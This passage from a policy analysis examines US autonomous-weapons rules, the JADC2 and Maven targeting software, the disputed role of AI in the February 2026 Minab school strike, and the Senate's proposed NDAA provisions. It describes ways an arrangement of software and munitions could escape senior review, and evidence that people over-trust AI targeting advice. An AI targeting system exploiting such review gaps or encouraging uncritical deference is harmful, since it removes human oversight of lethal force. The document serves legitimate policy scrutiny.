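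Finally, suppose the officer only sets criteria, such as any launcher of that model within a marked area for the next six hours, and the software assigns and launches the rockets. The software, battery and rockets together meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system. If an officer can watch the system and stop it, it is operator-supervised, but supervision alone does not exempt an attack from senior review. The "event-driven" authorities in the JADC2 strategy could come close to this arrangement.

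A programme manager could avoid that conclusion by assessing the software and the rocket separately. On this reading, the Directive does not apply to the software because it is not a weapon. The rocket is not autonomous, since it cannot choose a target, nor is it semi-autonomous, since no operator selected what it hits. The Directive would therefore not cover the arrangement with the least human involvement.

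The better reading treats the pieces as one weapon system, because the dictionary's definition includes "all related equipment" and the Directive requires review of modifications that make an existing weapon autonomous. But JADC2 connects systems that different offices buy. One office runs Maven and the Army owns the battery, and each may think it has no autonomous weapon to submit. A Pentagon working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks.

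Officials might also claim an exemption by calling the strike local defence if the launcher was about to fire on an American base. But the text refers to weapons that "intercept" attacks, which fits shooting down a missile better than hitting its launcher. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles fits more easily if the launcher was threatening American drones. Both exemptions require the target to be equipment, which complicates either claim because launchers have crews.

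Whether a system counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous may also depend on which functions are turned on. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do. Tan cites Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. Software that could launch a weapon by itself might likewise be delivered with that function turned off. Commanders are not allowed to turn it on without the senior approval required for an autonomous weapon.

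### Whether the definition should follow the software

In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose a definition of an autonomous weapon system that covers the commanding software as well as the munition, if either can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that this follows the Directive's own logic, since the Pentagon already classifies weapons by who chooses the target. Their argument is convincing where the officer only sets criteria, because the software then chooses the target and reviewers ought to examine it.

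Bondar and Mande's definition would exclude software when an officer approves each target. But they also write that it would cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader and would seem to include a tool that only nominates targets. Under a broad rule, if the software had an autonomous mode, senior officials would have to review it again after each substantial change to its algorithms, while Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Bondar and Mande also want the military to start experimenting with autonomy now.

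Tan prefers smaller edits, in which the Pentagon would explain how narrowly defined a target group must be and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit in the directive. The first edit would help with the scattered launchers. On software that fires by itself, Just Security raises the same concern as CSIS, that autonomy may come to lie in a network rather than in a single weapon, but offers no definition to address it. Tan also treats it as uncertain whether "any armored vehicle" is too broad to be a target group, although the directive's 2023 text already excludes general classes.

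Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want to ban weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and autonomous weapons that target people. No definition would provide such a ban. The ban would probably cover software that launches on preset criteria, although "meaningful" is no more exact than the directive's "appropriate". It is less clear whether the ban would help when an officer approves each target but hardly looks at it.

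Some of their objections to the 2023 wording are weaker. They feared that the Pentagon had narrowed "unintended engagement" to attacks on the wrong target, leaving out other harm to civilians, but the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. They also regretted that it had deleted a phrase about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", but the new text mentions interference by such parties several times.

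Pentagon officials answer that the Directive was never meant to ban anything. Horowitz calls the senior review a simple checklist, based on existing rules, that any weapon should be able to pass. He imagines a commander sending a future uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft picks out the bombers itself, and the commander is accountable for the result. Software that fires at launchers using an officer's criteria works the same way, so he would presumably allow it if it passed the review. But he thinks autonomy is easier to get right on a "cleaner" battlefield, so it would be harder in a wood beside a road with civilian lorries.

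This defence depends on the Pentagon using the process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. When asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic concluded that the requirement had apparently never been used. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required review, or perhaps officials had used waivers. The public evidence does not show which.

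Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, is more worried about what the Pentagon might remove. In a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of how changes could endanger American troops and civilians. He also argued that an ally whose citizens die in an accident might restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

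He also asked how the new Directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". This concern best fits how the military uses Maven now. If the software labels an allied launcher as hostile and the officer trusts the label, the crew could die even though no autonomous weapon was involved.

Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him later in June. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy might be outdated in six months, which is an argument for frequent updates. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could help by writing the human role into law.

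If the update is late, officials may have used the time for the analysis Gallego wanted, but extra time would not protect the senior review. If the Pentagon dropped the review, it would have to notify Congress of the change once and would then have no waivers to report. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

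## The school strike in Iran and the Senate's proposed rules

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, human approval did not prevent a strike on a primary school in the southern town of Minab. AI's role in the strike is disputed, but the case is still a useful test of human approval and of the rules a Senate committee wrote for military AI just over three months later.

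### What happened at Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 11:20 a.m. Staff had just begun calling parents to collect their children because the war had started. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in air strikes, counts at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, but in April the local prosecutor put the total at 156. Boys and girls had separate floors, and most of the dead pupils were boys, although American accounts often call it a girls' school.

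The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified the wreckage as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to have. Video shows another Tomahawk hitting the Iranian Revolutionary Guards base next door. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept blame and called the site an active base. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but in July he conceded that "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was the cause.

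In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out this strike and one on a sports facility the same day, and that both were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the Pentagon's own investigation in April. In October the Pentagon reportedly planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and it does not appear to have released it since.

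### How the school became a target

The school building had once belonged to the base. Publicly available satellite images show a wall between the two by 2016, the school's brightly coloured walls by 2018, and playground markings in the months before the war. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.

The rest comes mostly from unnamed officials. Officers at Central Command reportedly produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to press reports summarised by 25 Democrats in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Others reportedly reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

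The most damaging allegation is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Cohen reported this for CNN in July, citing unnamed sources, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If these reports are right, the people who approved the strike had a reason to stop and check the intelligence.

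The Pentagon had also made a 90% cut to the civilian-harm teams that help vet targets, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Wes Bryant, who used to run civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon, told AP that officials knew their no-strike list was out of date and that work on updating it stopped under Hegseth. Central Command denied reports that it had only one person on the job, but would not say how many it had.

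The military also learned from the strike more slowly than it could have. Analysts normally do a full review of the imagery and other intelligence after a major strike. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered one by early July, and Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, even though other commanders were still striking Iran. A US official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace the usual review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years.

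### What Maven contributed

The military certainly used Maven in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. Earlier public descriptions of Maven had given little detail about ranking targets. Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Neither report establishes that Maven or Claude suggested the school.

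Accounts conflict over why the school was targeted. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, reported that people familiar with the strike blamed human analysts and thought AI unlikely to make this kind of error. The technology scholar Kevin Baker puts more weight on the software. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, summarise his view that old information led Maven to target the school. In Baker's words, after some people failed to update a database, "other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

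Maven could have proposed the school as a target from the old record, or it could have ranked a target that officers had already listed and paired it with a missile. The target could also have bypassed Maven entirely. The reports that officers created the coordinates from agency data fit the second and third possibilities better than the first, but don't rule out the first. In all three cases, the record was wrong before Project Maven began in 2017, because the wall was up by 2016.

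Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). This often-quoted accuracy figure is of limited use here because the data date from 2024 or earlier, which is old for this technology, and because a model can recognise a building without detecting that it has become a school.

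Baker's point about speed is harder to dismiss, because a headquarters that can strike 1,000 targets in a day has 1,000 records to check. But the military had weeks to plan the opening strikes. If an analyst needs an hour to compare one fixed site with current imagery, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The hour is a guess, but the estimate suggests that lack of time alone doesn't explain the failure. The military may have had too few people to do the checking, or commanders may not have wanted to wait for it.

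### Human approval as a safeguard

People apparently reviewed this target repeatedly. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in July that the school was on preselected lists of "verified targets" (Kaine 2026). An officer who opened the target's file would have seen a naval facility, and Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt this unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. More time would not have helped an officer who only reread the same file. Approval adds protection when the approver has information from a source other than the record used to select the target.

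A second weakness is that people defer to machines. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw ambiguous images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision more than half the time, which substantially reduced their accuracy.

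Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course such as the Army's eight-hour block for Maven operators could leave them near the point where over-reliance is greatest. They may not, because both experiments tested members of the public rather than trained targeting staff with a commander waiting for an answer.

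If CNN's sources are right, commanders at Minab made the opposite mistake by going ahead despite a warning from the software. Training officers to be more sceptical of machines would not have prevented this, and might make such mistakes more likely.

Defenders of military AI reply that people also make targeting errors, and that software could catch what they miss. This argument is persuasive for the 2019 note. The analyst noticed the school but recorded it in a tool that could not pass the remark on, and JADC2 is meant to fix this kind of problem. A vision model could also be well suited to the tedious job of comparing old and new images of every fixed site on a target list and marking the ones that had changed.

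The argument is less persuasive for the ignored warnings, because a better detector would only have produced another alert to dismiss. The software would need to hold back any fixed target with an old record until a named officer had checked it against recent imagery. Waiting a day usually does little harm when the target is a building, though the same rule would be a bad one for a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes.

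The Pentagon's AI policies apply to little of this. A cruise missile sent to coordinates that officers chose needs no senior review under the Directive, and this one seems to have hit what they aimed it at. The Principles would cover Maven if it handled the target, and the traceable principle calls for auditable data sources, but an intelligence database is not AI just because AI reads from it. The rule that most plainly applies is an older one from the customary laws of war, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed this out after the strike, and the duty is the same whatever software the attacker uses.

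### The Senate committee's provisions

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and AI into its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. It sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The rules mostly follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and borrow heavily from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

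The draft repeats the Directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would turn the existing senior review into law. It also specifies what a system must have more fully than the Directive does. The table applies each main provision to the Minab strike, on the generous assumption that the targeting software there would have counted as a covered system.

| Provision | Likely effect at Minab |
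|---|---|
| Human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" over force | Little. Commanders reportedly made the decision |
| Supervision, with means to intervene, terminate or take manual control | Little. People could already have stopped the strike |
| Adequate monitoring data for those in control | Some, if it included the age of the intelligence, though they reportedly had that warning |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Would not prevent the strike, but could settle what Maven did |
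| Realistic testing | Might have prevented it, if testers had tried out-of-date records |
| Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Too late for Minab, but an earlier near miss might have exposed the problem |
| Ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | None |

If "covered systems" means only weapons that select their own targets, the rules would not cover Maven as long as an officer approves each strike. The requirement to record selection logic makes most sense for software that proposes targets, which suggests a wider scope but doesn't establish it. Even a definition that included Maven could leave out the intelligence database and the unconnected tool that held the analyst's note.

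The records provision would be the most useful one after a strike like this. Investigators could see which entry the software read, whether it ranked the school or just passed it along, and who dismissed the warning. With those records, people inside the Pentagon, at least, would have had an answer to the months-long argument over whether to blame AI.

Testing is the best hope for prevention. Under the committee's proposal, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, would have to ensure that covered systems function as expected against adaptive enemies and are robust enough to minimise failures. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the director's office by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Congress can refuse the cut. If it doesn't, the office could end up meeting the testing rule only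 on paper. Testers would also have to look for failures that no enemy causes, because the strike in Iran went wrong without anyone there having to deceive the software.

The nuclear ban is the firmest provision, but it is quite narrow. It covers the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left it out. Command software could therefore still draw up or rank a list of nuclear targets, as long as a person made the decision to launch. The experiments on deference to machine advice are a reason to worry about that gap.

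### Whether to write the rules into law

The main argument for a statute is that the Pentagon could not rewrite it. In NSPM-11, which ordered the rewrite of the Directive, Trump also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The Senate provision would protect the senior review, but repeating "appropriate levels" in a law would not require a human in the loop. The added requirements for supervision and intervention would do more to keep people involved. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer overstate the provision's effect when they write that it would effectively override Trump's instruction by preventing the removal of people from the kill chain.

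Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told the same reporters that Congress was also responding to allies, who fear that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if an autonomous system killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker. The Minab strike complicates this argument, because it apparently involved many human decision-makers and the public still doesn't know who they were.

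The usual argument against legislating, that the technology changes too fast, is a fair objection to fixed technical standards, but most of these provisions do not set such standards. A duty to record why a system selected a target, for example, should remain relevant through several generations of models. Senator Rounds's worry about outdated policy does apply more strongly to a statute than to a directive, because Congress must amend a statute.

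A better objection is that the rules address only part of the problem. Reed and Kelly both signed the July letter to Hegseth, which included questions about unconnected databases, stale intelligence, and whether the Pentagon had enough trained targeting staff. The AI provisions barely address these issues. The committee had finished its draft about a month before CNN reported the ignored warnings, so the senators had less information in June than in July.

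Kelly voted against the bill even though it included his provision, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency over the war. "We cannot write them another blank check," he said. Transparency also matters for the AI rules, because logs and an incident repository help Congress only if the Pentagon hands them over. The 25 senators gave Hegseth until 20 July to produce the full Minab investigation. Nearly three months after that deadline, he reportedly still planned to withhold it.
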